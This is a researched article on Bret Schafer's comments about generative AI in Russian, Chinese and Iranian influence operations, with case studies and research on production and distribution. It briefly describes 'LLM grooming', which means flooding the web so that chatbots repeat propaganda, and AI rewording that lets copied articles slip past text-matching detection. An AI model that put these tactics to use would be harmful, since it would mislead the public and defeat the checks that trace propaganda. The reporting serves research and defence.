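# Bret Schafer on generative AI and state-backed disinformation

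## Who is Bret Schafer, and what has he said about AI?

Bret Schafer researches how governments, chiefly those of Russia, China and Iran, try to shape opinion in other countries. Through 2025 he was a senior fellow at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project on foreign interference at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank in Washington. He now works for ISD-US, the American branch of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation.

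Reporters often ask Schafer about artificial intelligence. A government that wants to sway foreigners has to make its material and then get people to see it. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has clearly made the material cheaper to produce, but its effect on distribution is much less obvious. Schafer has addressed AI mostly in short interviews and press comments, so the dates and exact wording of his remarks matter a lot.

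### Career and the Hamilton dashboard

Schafer came to the subject from entertainment. According to a biography by the German Marshall Fund, he spent more than ten years in television and film, including work at Cartoon Network and freelance writing for Warner Brothers. He also worked as a radio host in Budapest and played semi-professional baseball in Germany. His first degree, from Northwestern University, is in communications. He also has a master's from the University of Southern California in public diplomacy, which involves addressing foreign publics directly instead of through their governments. This background is relevant to his later remarks on AI, which are often about tone, style, and why an audience would enjoy a piece of propaganda.

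Articles from before 2026 give Schafer's old job, leading the alliance's information manipulation team. ISD (2025) announced in December that the alliance and ISD-US would merge under the ISD-US name on 1 January 2026. In *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*, David Salvo, the alliance's managing director, said the merger would end the alliance "as a formal initiative", though its website stays online as an archive. ISD's *Bret Schafer* page lists his current title as Senior Director of Policy & Research, Information Operations.

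Schafer is most closely associated with Hamilton 2.0, a public website that collects what the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments and their media publish openly. The German Marshall Fund calls him the site's creator and manager. Atlas, a policy data firm, also takes credit for creating the dashboard on its *Hamilton 2.0 dashboard* page and says it manages the data collection. Presumably Schafer shaped and ran the project while Atlas built it.

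An earlier version worked quite differently. From August 2017 the alliance ran Hamilton 68, which followed a changing list of more than 600 Twitter accounts with links to Russian influence activity. In the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the wording is that the accounts had these links "wittingly or unwittingly", and the second adverb points to a real weakness: an account on the list might belong to a Russian operative, or to an American who simply liked the same stories. The alliance dropped the dashboard in December 2018 and turned to official and state-backed accounts. (It has since defended Hamilton 68 against press reports that, in its view, ignored the published methodology.)

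Hamilton 2.0 mostly avoids that problem, since there is little doubt about who runs an embassy's account. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The Alliance for Securing Democracy Launches Hamilton 2.0 Dashboard*, it covered only Russia at launch, tracking more than 140 diplomatic and media accounts on Twitter, four state-sponsored news sites, the television news of RT (Russia's state-funded international broadcaster) and two of RT's YouTube channels. It later added China and Iran, as well as Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and foreign ministries' press releases, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Hamilton 2.0 dashboard* page. The site summarises the topics and narratives in this material, and a companion tool lets users search the full archive. A user could check, for example, how much attention Russian diplomats gave to an American election in a given month and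 whether Chinese outlets took up the same themes.

The Hamilton dashboard records what state outlets publish, but doesn't measure whether anyone believes it. It doesn't cover covert accounts, which pose as ordinary citizens or local newspapers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy acknowledged these limits, writing that the dashboard "provides the questions, not the answers". The dashboard's tally of topics also doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote the posts. On 13 July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Twitter cut off the dashboard's access to its data. If a government had then begun using AI to write thousands of posts for hidden accounts, Hamilton would not have shown them.

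### The basic terms

An influence operation is an organised attempt, often by a state and often hiding its source, to shape what people abroad believe or discuss. Some researchers use a longer name for much the same thing. ISD's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* page applies that name to manipulative, intentional and coordinated activity by a state, a proxy or some other group. Neither definition requires the content to be false, so a true story about a real scandal can serve an influence operation if a thousand fake accounts push it.

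The basic production tool is the large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It learns to produce and translate language from huge amounts of text. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI that depicts a person saying or doing something they did not. AI slop is low-quality AI-generated material published in bulk, sometimes with no political purpose.

Distribution is everything that puts content in front of people, such as accounts, websites, search results, influencers and broadcasters. Audience capture here means that a propagandist wins and keeps a following. (The phrase also commonly means that followers come to shape what a creator says.) Information laundering means passing state propaganda through other outlets to hide its origin, as when a ministry's claim appears in what looks like a small-town newspaper. LLM grooming means publishing material in bulk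 so that chatbots will learn or retrieve it, and then repeat it. This is most likely to work in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that propaganda dominates what a search or chatbot finds.

### His comments on AI, from the 2024 election to the Iran war

Warnings about AI were common during the 2024 US presidential campaign. C4ISRNET's *Disinformation creates precarious year for democracy, experts warn* (May 2024) collected several of them. Microsoft had found Chinese accounts using AI-generated pictures to spread the claim that an American "meteorological weapon" caused the 2023 fires on Maui. Two research organisations, the Soufan Center and the Council on Foreign Relations, named AI as their top concern for the November election.

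Schafer spoke on the same theme, but the Alliance for Securing Democracy's notices of his appearances give the topics and not his words. He and his colleague Rachael Dean Wilson joined a discussion of AI and the 2024 election with participants including Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, the Maricopa County supervisor Bill Gates, and members of the McCain Institute. The alliance, rather than Schafer, described AI there as "a new, low-cost weapon" for anyone, at home or abroad, who wanted to interfere. In an interview with FOX 8 Live, which the alliance did not date, he discussed the effect of AI-generated disinformation on elections and how state and local officials could prepare. His list of press mentions also includes an undated article, the German Marshall Fund's *Examining Generative AI*, whose headline refers to AI impersonations and to election interference in the United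 States, Japan and Slovakia. These records are not enough to reliably establish his views at the time.

In July 2025, after Amazon withdrew some error-filled biographies of Scottish politicians, Schafer said in an Alliance for Securing Democracy newsletter that "AI slop" worried him more for the information space at large than for the Scottish election. He commented more fully on 21 October in a Time magazine article about American domestic politics, Schneid and Chow's *How Trump’s Use of AI Videos Is Changing His Political Playbook* (2025). President Trump had just posted an AI-made video of himself wearing a crown in a fighter jet that dropped what looked like excrement on protesters. Schafer called the trend a "complete shift" in political communication. He said that memes that once belonged on Reddit had moved into the speech of elected leaders, and that he did not think it was good for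 the country for politicians to adopt the manner of podcasters and "partisan communicators".

Schafer objects to a style in these remarks. He doesn't mention foreign governments, and deception isn't really the issue, since hardly anyone would mistake the fighter-jet video for real footage. One could fairly reply that the style doesn't depend on AI, because Schneid and Chow themselves trace Trump's combative, meme-driven manner back nearly a decade. Trump already had his audience before AI made the spectacle easier to produce.

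Two weeks later, on 4 November 2025, Schafer discussed authoritarian states with the host Evan Dawson on *Connections*, a local radio programme in Rochester, New York, where he was a guest of the World Affairs Council. WXXI News' *AI, propaganda, and the future of democracy* (2025) attributes to him the view that authoritarian governments are harnessing AI to undermine democracies. The Alliance for Securing Democracy went a little further in its own notice, writing that these governments have used AI to "supercharge the spread" of false or polarising information. That phrase credits AI with spreading material as well as making it, but both accounts are summaries by other people, and the wording may not be Schafer's.

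He made his most substantial remarks in 2026, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran began a war in February. In early March he told the BBC that AI-made war propaganda was nothing new, but it struck him that major state media outlets were repeatedly publishing forgeries, which suggested to him "a feature of their war reporting rather than a bug". ISD's *AI floods the Iran conflict narrative with misinformation and state influence* (2026) reproduces the comment.

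This is his most pointed claim about AI, and it is about overt state media, the kind of outlet that Hamilton tracks and where one might have expected the least need for forgery. The repetition is decent evidence of a habit but weaker evidence of a plan, because a newsroom with little verified information might also lift fakes from social media without checking them. ISD noted in the same place that internet shutdowns and censorship had left very little verified information from inside Iran. Knowing who made the clips and whether the outlets ever withdrew any would help distinguish a plan from a failure to check.

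A week later, according to ISD's *Iran floods global social media with AI content during ongoing conflict* (2026), he told Fox News that the material was not meant for Iranians, who were largely cut off from the internet, and that its makers wanted Iran's capabilities to look far greater than anything seen so far. He also said some videos have telltale flaws, such as unnatural camera movements or smoke and fire that behave inconsistently, but that people scrolling through their phones easily miss them. US Central Command, also responding to the viral claims, described Iran's approach as quantity over quality. This fits Schafer's point, since crude fakes can still mislead people who don't look closely.

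By the spring, reporters were asking Schafer more about jokes than forgeries. Iran's official accounts had begun to post memes, and pro-Iranian groups and the country's embassies were sharing Lego-style videos that mocked the United States and its president. Schafer told the New York Times, in remarks that appear in ISD's *Iran’s novel approach to war propaganda* (2026), that the campaign used the internet language of Gen Z and had turned a brutal regime into a "plucky, fun underdog". In May he told the Wall Street Journal that the accounts were getting the traction one would expect of high-profile individuals, and ISD's *Iran’s meme strategy blurs the line between entertainment and propaganda* (2026) includes his estimate that engagement had risen thirtyfold since before the war. The figure is probably based on *Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war*, by his colleagues Sikora and Bodnar (2026),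 who studied the X accounts of Iranian embassies and officials and found that their provocations included AI-generated videos of President Trump.

These two quotations don't mention AI, so they show his view of memes directly and his view of AI only indirectly. The thirtyfold rise means that far more people reacted to the posts, but a war that put Iran in the headlines every day would have raised the numbers to some degree whatever the embassies posted. Only opinion surveys could show whether foreigners now think better of the regime, as "underdog" implies.

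Schafer's views on Trump's videos and Iran's deepfakes are on record in his own words, but his views on AI in the 2024 election and his general case about authoritarian governments come from other people's summaries. Without a quotation from 2024 for comparison, it is hard to say whether he changed his mind. His topics shifted from elections to American memes to Iranian war propaganda, but they followed the news. If anything, his later remarks are very similar, since his complaint about the White House in October 2025 and his comment about Tehran the following April both describe governments that have adopted the internet's joking style. He does not say in any of the quotations whether AI matters more for making propaganda or for distributing it, and his research on how state media spreads is a better guide to his thinking about distribution.

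## What does AI change in the making of propaganda?

The most direct way to learn what AI does for propagandists is to compare one operation before and after it starts using AI. Researchers can rarely do this, but they could with DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation. It posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and an off-the-shelf design. In September 2023 its operators began putting stories through a large language model, and they carelessly left traces.

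### More text for less money

For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete record of the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied stories from a few partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the outlets' references to themselves with "DC Weekly". After that date the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, mostly by Fox News and Russian state media, but the wording was new. One article from the first day of this rewriting carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover model output about its instructions, such as to take a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also used the model to score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to run.

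Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had been less active in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid overstating the increase. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

Output probably rose because AI gave the operators more articles to work from. Copying and pasting was already easy, but it worked only with outlets that had the right slant, and those outlets publish only so much. With a model, the operators could add the slant to a mainstream article or translate a Russian one into English. The range of subjects also widened. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and higher when it spreads over several, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

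Extra articles would be of little use if readers trusted them less, so the researchers gave 880 American adults articles from a set of twenty about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods increased readers' agreement with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and credibility ratings were practically the same.

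Human writers at partisan outlets wrote the older articles, so the model was matching ordinary partisan journalism, not highly skilled Russian propaganda. The participants were also recruited through a survey platform, so nobody had to draw them to the site.

Nobody outside the DC Weekly operation knows what it cost. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives one older benchmark, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak during the 2016 US election. DC Weekly averaged around 650 articles a week on a single website. The two operations aren't really alike, because the agency's staff invented personas and ran hundreds of accounts, while DC Weekly mostly reworked other people's news.

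That kind of labour hasn't gone away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The user's status reports referred to hundreds of human operators and thousands of fake accounts, as well as locally run AI models. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

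### Translation

A Russian operation that wanted to reach Americans once needed fluent English writers, or had to put up with mistakes that gave it away. Now an operator can write an instruction in Russian and get back passable English or Spanish.

The clearest case is Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to it. Their users typically wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also generated batches of short English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar and seemed to be in different parts of the world. Besides translating, ChatGPT let one Russian speaker write comments for many accounts that appeared to belong to foreigners.

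In one of those batches, the user got seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI text. The company has an interest in finding that its product was not the decisive factor, and six tweets are a tiny sample, but the gap in views is very large for posts from one prompt.

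The same user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious of the user's projects had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and free translation would save only a small part of that.

Chinese operators also use the method. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) describe a network they call Falsos Amigos. The network's 11 websites and 16 social media accounts passed on articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in languages including English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. AI almost certainly produced the translations and summaries, but the operators carelessly left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures.

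According to Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), Russian operators mostly rely on tools anyone can buy or download, while Chinese operators can draw on strong domestic models. A ban by an American company is therefore likely to inconvenience the Russians more. Schafer has no recorded comment on translation.

### Synthetic audio and video

Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a real person to read any script in that person's voice. Similar tools animate a face or produce a whole scene from a written description, so a propagandist doesn't need a presenter, a studio or a location.

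As early as 2023, the pro-China network Spamouflage promoted videos with AI-generated newsreaders. Graphika traced the newsreaders to a commercial service from the British company Synthesia. The European Union's diplomatic service reports that by 2025 the Russian operations Storm-1516 and Operation Overload had moved from generic computer voices to cloned ones (EEAS, 2026).

Some of this material doesn't need to fool anyone, because a viewer can know that a picture is artificial and still take its point. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, fake Russian accounts shared AI-generated pictures of chaos and crime in German landscapes to discredit one party and promote its opponents. In a joint assessment of that election, the Alliance for Securing Democracy and other organisations found that Kremlin-linked operations had combined AI-generated content with two means of distribution,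 bot networks and sanctioned media outlets.

Realism matters more when a video is supposed to be evidence, but people watching on their phones can miss even crude flaws, as Schafer said of the Iranian war footage.

### AI-written news sites

A fake newspaper needs hundreds of ordinary articles about crime, sport and politics so that the planted story doesn't stand out, and a language model is good at the dull work of writing them.

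Wack and colleagues think most of DC Weekly's articles served mainly as this kind of backdrop. The site helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten Fox News articles didn't spread that story themselves, but they made the site that carried it look respectable. Such sites cost so little to fill that their owners can afford to lose one. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, several near-copies appeared within months.

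A related Russian network, CopyCop, uses the method on an industrial scale. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that it added more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating media and political organisations in the United States, France and Canada. Others posed as fact-checkers writing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The sites often run nearly identical headlines, and occasionally one publishes the instructions given to the AI model along with the article.

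Schafer comes closest to addressing this in his remarks on the Amazon biographies. He told the Alliance for Securing Democracy's newsletter that very few such publications were "likely to attract sizable audiences", and that his concern was that language models might learn from them. His point about audiences probably holds for most of CopyCop's sites too. But DC Weekly didn't need a large regular readership as long as one story spread beyond the site.

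### How much propaganda now uses AI?

The best available count comes from the EEAS, which recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them, or 27%. In 2024 it found AI in 41 of 505 incidents, so the share roughly tripled. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the foreword to the 2025 figures that the use of AI has grown "exponentially", but two annual totals are too few to establish that.

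An incident here is a deliberate act of deception by one or more actors, whatever its size. A cloned voice that fifty people heard counts as one incident, as does a fake that spread across a continent. An incident counts as involving AI whether a model made the entire video or only translated the caption. The number of incidents therefore doesn't measure how much of the content AI generated or how many people saw it.

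The EEAS monitors only some regions and languages, and 88% of the material it logged was on X, partly because X's data is easier to get. It warns that the sample isn't representative. Well-written AI text also leaves few traces, so the count of 147 could easily be too low. But some of the growth may come from analysts now looking harder for AI.

### Has the quality improved?

In 2023 researchers at Georgetown, Stanford and OpenAI predicted that language models would make influence operations more persuasive as well as larger. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy revisited the question in November 2025, using well-documented operations including CopyCop, Spamouflage and Operation Overload. They found that AI had made the operations faster and larger, but that the quality was generally low. The material was full of poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters, template websites and profile pictures that still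 had an AI tool's watermark. The EEAS reached a similar conclusion about 2025, although it thought some video impersonations, notably during Moldova's elections, were becoming more credible.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* argues nearly the reverse. The company compared covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and found that the accounts had halved their posting. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account went from posting in two languages to posting in six. Accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep.

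Two Six is a vendor, so it benefits when adversaries seem sophisticated, and it provides its full report only on request. Its figures are still interesting, but they are stronger evidence of better disguise than of better content. More pictures may just mean more slop. The company says only that the accounts are "probably" using AI for translation, and a person can slow down a posting schedule without AI. Its method also leaves out throwaway accounts that exist to push a single story, which likely post a lot of the crude material. If X has become better at removing obvious bots, the remaining accounts will look more human even if nobody has improved them.

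Graphika's sample has the opposite bias. Its researchers could study only operations that someone had caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch.

The DC Weekly experiment, which relied on readers' judgments instead of analysts', suggests that AI text was already good enough in 2023 to match the partisan articles it replaced. The quality of AI video has been less consistent, at least in the cases researchers had documented by the end of 2025. The tools are still improving, so a list of telltale flaws from 2025 is a poor guide to what an operator can make now.

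### Does a successful fake need AI?

In October 2024, Schafer joined a discussion of AI and elections at which Arizona's secretary of state said that not much AI-generated material had appeared so far, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. A fake video spread widely a week later, but making it seems to have required no AI.

The video showed hands opening mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and ripping up the votes for Donald Trump. Fortune (2024) noted that the ballots closely resembled real ones, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) pointed out that the envelopes were the wrong colour. The next day ODNI (2024), the office that oversees US intelligence, stated jointly with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video. On 1 November ODNI and its partners said Russians had also manufactured a second video, in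 which supposed Haitian immigrants claimed to be voting illegally in Georgia.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, attributed the Bucks County video to Storm-1516. He told PolitiFact that the man in it seemed to have a West African accent, and that the network "routinely employs actors" from the immigrant community in St Petersburg. In an article by Tucker, he said the Georgia video matched the network's style and way of spreading material. The French agency VIGINUM, which studied 77 Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025, also describes a mix of deepfakes and videos with amateur actors. These are separate categories in the full French report from VIGINUM's parent body, the SGDSN.

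All this suggests that someone filmed the Bucks County video with real people and props. They may have used AI at some stage, but nothing in the video required it.

According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*, the two videos had hundreds of thousands of views on X. A Russian agent paid an American influencer $100 to post the Georgia video. Schafer's colleague David Salvo attributed its spread to its subject, Haitian immigrants, who were already the target of a rumour that they were eating pets in Ohio.

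Schafer discussed the false videos on CNN. In remarks from CNN that week quoted by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, he said Russian campaigns had shifted their target from candidates and policies to Americans' "trust of the actual administration" of elections, which he called a "real fault line". The quoted remarks don't mention AI, and his explanation applies equally to staged and AI-generated videos.

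Storm-1516 has since taken up AI on a large scale. Microsoft's analysts counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from the network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. That is about eleven a day, far more than a troupe of amateur actors in St Petersburg could film. However, the EEAS found that average viewers could easily spot the network's AI videos from 2025, and that few people engaged with them.

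## Does cheaper content reach more people?

A network like Storm-1516 can now make videos very cheaply, but people still have limited time to watch them, and most have never heard of the accounts that post them. On this view, the ability to distribute content and attract an audience limits influence operations much more than the ability to produce it.

### The arithmetic of reach

Total views equal the number of items published times the average views per item. A hypothetical operation that publishes 100 articles a month, each with 20 views, gets 2,000 views in all. If AI lets it publish 1,000 articles and the average holds, the total rises to 20,000, which is still a tiny audience in a country of millions. The average could also fall, because more articles would be competing for the same few readers. A single post by a popular influencer with 200,000 views would get ten times as many views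 as the whole month's output.

The average is misleading, though, because online views are very uneven. Suppose instead that one item in 100 gets 50,000 views. The same operation then goes from one such success a month to ten, and the extra output is well worth having. Bodnar, who co-wrote the study of Iran's meme accounts, made this point about Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that puts real news outlets' logos on fake videos. "If one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win," he said in City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025). The campaign also seems partly intended to waste fact-checkers' time, which a large volume of videos can do even if nobody else watches them.

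Publishing more will help if items take off mostly by luck, but if success depends mostly on the account that posts them, another thousand items from an account with no followers will do very little. The six Rybar tweets, which did far better on a large account than on a small one, suggest that the account matters more. Storm-1516's behaviour also suggests this. According to NewsGuard, which tracks false news sites, the network published its claims on AI-powered imitation local newspapers until mid-2025, then began copying the names and logos of real outlets, apparently to gain visibility. It could already produce as many cheap articles as it wanted, so the change suggests that it also needed the reputation of real outlets.

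### How RT gets around its bans

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union sanctioned RT's parent company, and YouTube and Reddit blocked RT. RT kept its newsroom and never lacked content, but it lost many of its usual ways of reaching Western audiences, so its experience is a good guide to how much distribution matters.

*The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024) traced where RT's articles reappeared online. The five researchers, from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the University of Amsterdam and ISD, collected 1,547 English-language RT articles from 2023, including every opinion piece and a further set with "Zelensky" or "NATO" in the headline. A tool they had built, the Information Laundromat, searched for near-identical text through four search engines, a news database and a plagiarism checker, and scored each match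 from 0 to 100%. They ran the searches as if from the United States and from Belgium to see what difference the EU's ban on RT made.

The searches returned more than 60,000 links on 3,600 domains. After the researchers removed weak matches and five false hits, 386 domains remained. RT's own site didn't appear in the Belgian results, so the ban worked in a narrow sense. But the EU searches found more than 3,000 links to copies of RT articles on 316 other domains.

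RT's parent company owned at least one of the 386 domains, swentr.site ("rtnews" backwards), which it registered three days after the EU ban. The site is a complete copy of RT's, and Reddit's filter didn't catch its address. It turned up only in the American searches, but Reddit users linked to it and their posts appeared in Google results in Belgium, so a reader there could get past both Reddit's ban and Google's.

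Most of the other sites had no visible connection to RT. They included an Azerbaijani news site, a men's site with posts about grilling and off-road cars, several yoga and New Age sites, and Hezbollah's television channel. Some credited RT, while others presented the articles as their own. Schafer and his co-authors couldn't tell why the sites ran the articles, and some owners may only have wanted traffic.

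On YouTube, the researchers found more than a hundred videos in which a computer voice read RT articles aloud. Few people engaged with the videos, but they appeared in search results. Automation had made them cheap to produce, but any visibility they had came from search engines ranking YouTube highly.

Schafer and colleagues did not measure audiences. They note that some of the sites have large global readerships and others probably have almost none, so the count of 386 domains shows that RT's articles remained available, but not how many people read them. The arrangement has at least lasted. When the Alliance for Securing Democracy repeated the search for September and October 2024, 17 of the 20 most common reposting domains had already appeared in the first report.

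In the RT study, Schafer and his co-authors expected generative AI to make copies of RT articles harder to detect. Their tool tends to miss articles that someone has translated or heavily reworded. They had already found crude rewording on a fake local news site for Little Rock, Arkansas, which ran RT stories under the name "Judy Allen", with a portrait that was probably AI-generated. Software had altered the text so clumsily that "classified materials" became "delicate supplies". If they were right, cheaper production helps distribution in one way, because a filter that looks for matching text will miss a copy that a model has rewritten well.

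### Foreign messaging in the fifty states

Schafer's other main study of distribution, *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025), is about local targeting. It covers one foreign operation for each American state and the District of Columbia, and classifies the 51 cases with DISARM, a standard framework for describing influence tactics. Russia was responsible for 26 cases, China for 14 and Iran for two. Social media featured in 34 cases, traditional media in 12 and fake news sites in eight. Sikora and Schafer chose the cases partly for variety and warn that another criterion would have produced a different list, so the totals don't show how common each method is.

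The individual cases are more informative. In one, a Chinese company, Shanghai Haixun Technology, used a commercial newswire to place pro-Beijing articles on the websites of at least 32 American news outlets, including the Arizona Republic. Many were copied directly from Chinese state media, so the company needed a respectable place to publish rather than a person or an AI to write for it.

In 2024, Storm-1516 invented a San Francisco television station called KBSF-TV. Its website carried a false story that Kamala Harris had left a girl paralysed in a hit-and-run accident, with a video of a paid actor in a wheelchair. The site went offline within days, but Microsoft reported that the video had millions of views.

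In the Connecticut case, an Israeli ministry paid a marketing firm $2 million for a campaign aimed at members of Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal. The firm ran about 600 fake accounts that posted more than 2,000 comments a week, and it reportedly used OpenAI's tools to write posts. Writing was probably not the main expense in a $2 million campaign.

Schafer doesn't say in either study whether distribution matters more than AI, though it is reasonable to infer from the cases he has studied that it does. In the introduction to the states report, he and Sikora cite the US intelligence community's view that AI has let foreign states "improve and accelerate" their operations, and they add that it could help those states reach more Americans with more targeted content. The RT study describes a shift in research "from a focus on its content to a focus on its distribution", but it gives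 the bans on RT as the reason.

### Campaigns that few people saw

Recent operations that used AI mostly fit the inference. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns, probably run from China. One used comments and cartoons to blame data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which means that it stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond its own accounts.

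The operators had thought about distribution. The data centre group used ChatGPT to help with its work reports, one of which analysed Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertising tools and recommendation system. The group planned to combine believable everyday personas with paid advertisements. It also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. These efforts do not seem to have attracted a following.

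A Russian campaign promoting the International Burke Institute did somewhat better. The institute was supposedly a community of experts based in Israel, and its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its members. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 site articles investigators checked were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site on five platforms. Those posts typically had few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three, which covers campaigns that run on several platforms and show some signs of a real audience.

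Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, considers the institute's infrastructure more notable than its reach. She, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes AI as "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" influence operations. Her point about infrastructure is a fair warning against reading too much into the low numbers, because an audience takes time to build and OpenAI banned these users while they were still at work. OpenAI also sees only the operators who use its models.

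In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that older influences, including politicians' own willingness to lie, had overshadowed AI. They argue that a flood of AI misinformation would do harm only if AI helped liars more than honest people and the material both got people's attention and persuaded them. They call attention "the main bottleneck" because the internet already held more falsehoods than people wanted to read, and those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to go looking for it. In their view, more supply would matter only where there was unmet demand or a data void.

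Simon and Altay also cite an experiment in which campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. This result is also a problem for the argument from distribution, because the campaigners had already reached their audience.

Simon and Altay also expect material from unknown accounts to have little influence, because most people rely on a few trusted sources that would lose their reputation if they published fakes. That is less reassuring when a senator or a popular influencer repeats a false story.

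### Can AI help with distribution?

Besides being a way to publish more items, AI might raise the average views per item by working out whom to approach and running accounts that people want to follow.

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, GoLaxy appeared to be using AI to mine social media profiles and run invented personas that adapted their messages to particular audiences. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The company allegedly used its personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law.

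GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not released. The personas reportedly relied on DeepSeek's open reasoning model, which came out in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election. If GoLaxy was active in that election, it must have used an earlier system. There is also no figure for how many people the personas reached, and a file on a member of Congress does not show that the member read any message from them. The documents are better evidence of what a company close to the Chinese government wanted to do, or wanted to sell, than of what it achieved.

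Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that AI tools can help foreign actors "identify audiences to target" (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). It wasn't clear at the time whether anyone was using them that way against the midterms.

For a government with money, buying advertisements is simpler. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's influence campaigns since 2022 have reached millions of people this way. Advertising platforms already sort audiences by interest and location, so the buyer doesn't need an AI system for that.

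### How false stories got into Google searches

The best evidence that a foreign operation can get widespread attention comes from Clemson University. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied eleven false stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that President Zelensky or his wife had bought a luxury such as a yacht, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. The stories are unusually easy to trace because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before.

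For each story the researchers took all posts on X that mentioned the Zelenskys and calculated what share also contained the story's keywords. They did this for the four weeks before release, the week of release and the four weeks after, and did the same with Google searches. Their model treats each week's share as the story's own baseline plus an effect for that week:

share = story's baseline + effect of the week + error

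Before the stories' release, the keywords appeared in less than 0.1% of posts about the Zelenskys. That share averaged 7.5% in the first week after release and 1% in the second. X had about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so 7.5% would be roughly 39,000 posts in an average week. The stories' share of searches about Zelensky also rose from practically zero to more than 5% in the first week, then fell to 2.5% in the second and just under 1% in the third.

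The keyword counts include people who mocked or debunked a story, and some posts presumably came from accounts that Storm-1516 had paid. The searches are less open to these problems, though someone who looks up "Zelensky Bugatti" may well be checking a claim they doubt. The researchers also had a language model classify 40,000 posts, with fact-checks in a separate category. The share that accused Zelensky of corruption, or implied it, rose from 10% to about 17% in the week of a release. The model missed about four in ten of the corruption posts that human coders identified, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there would still be a rise if the model made similar mistakes every week.

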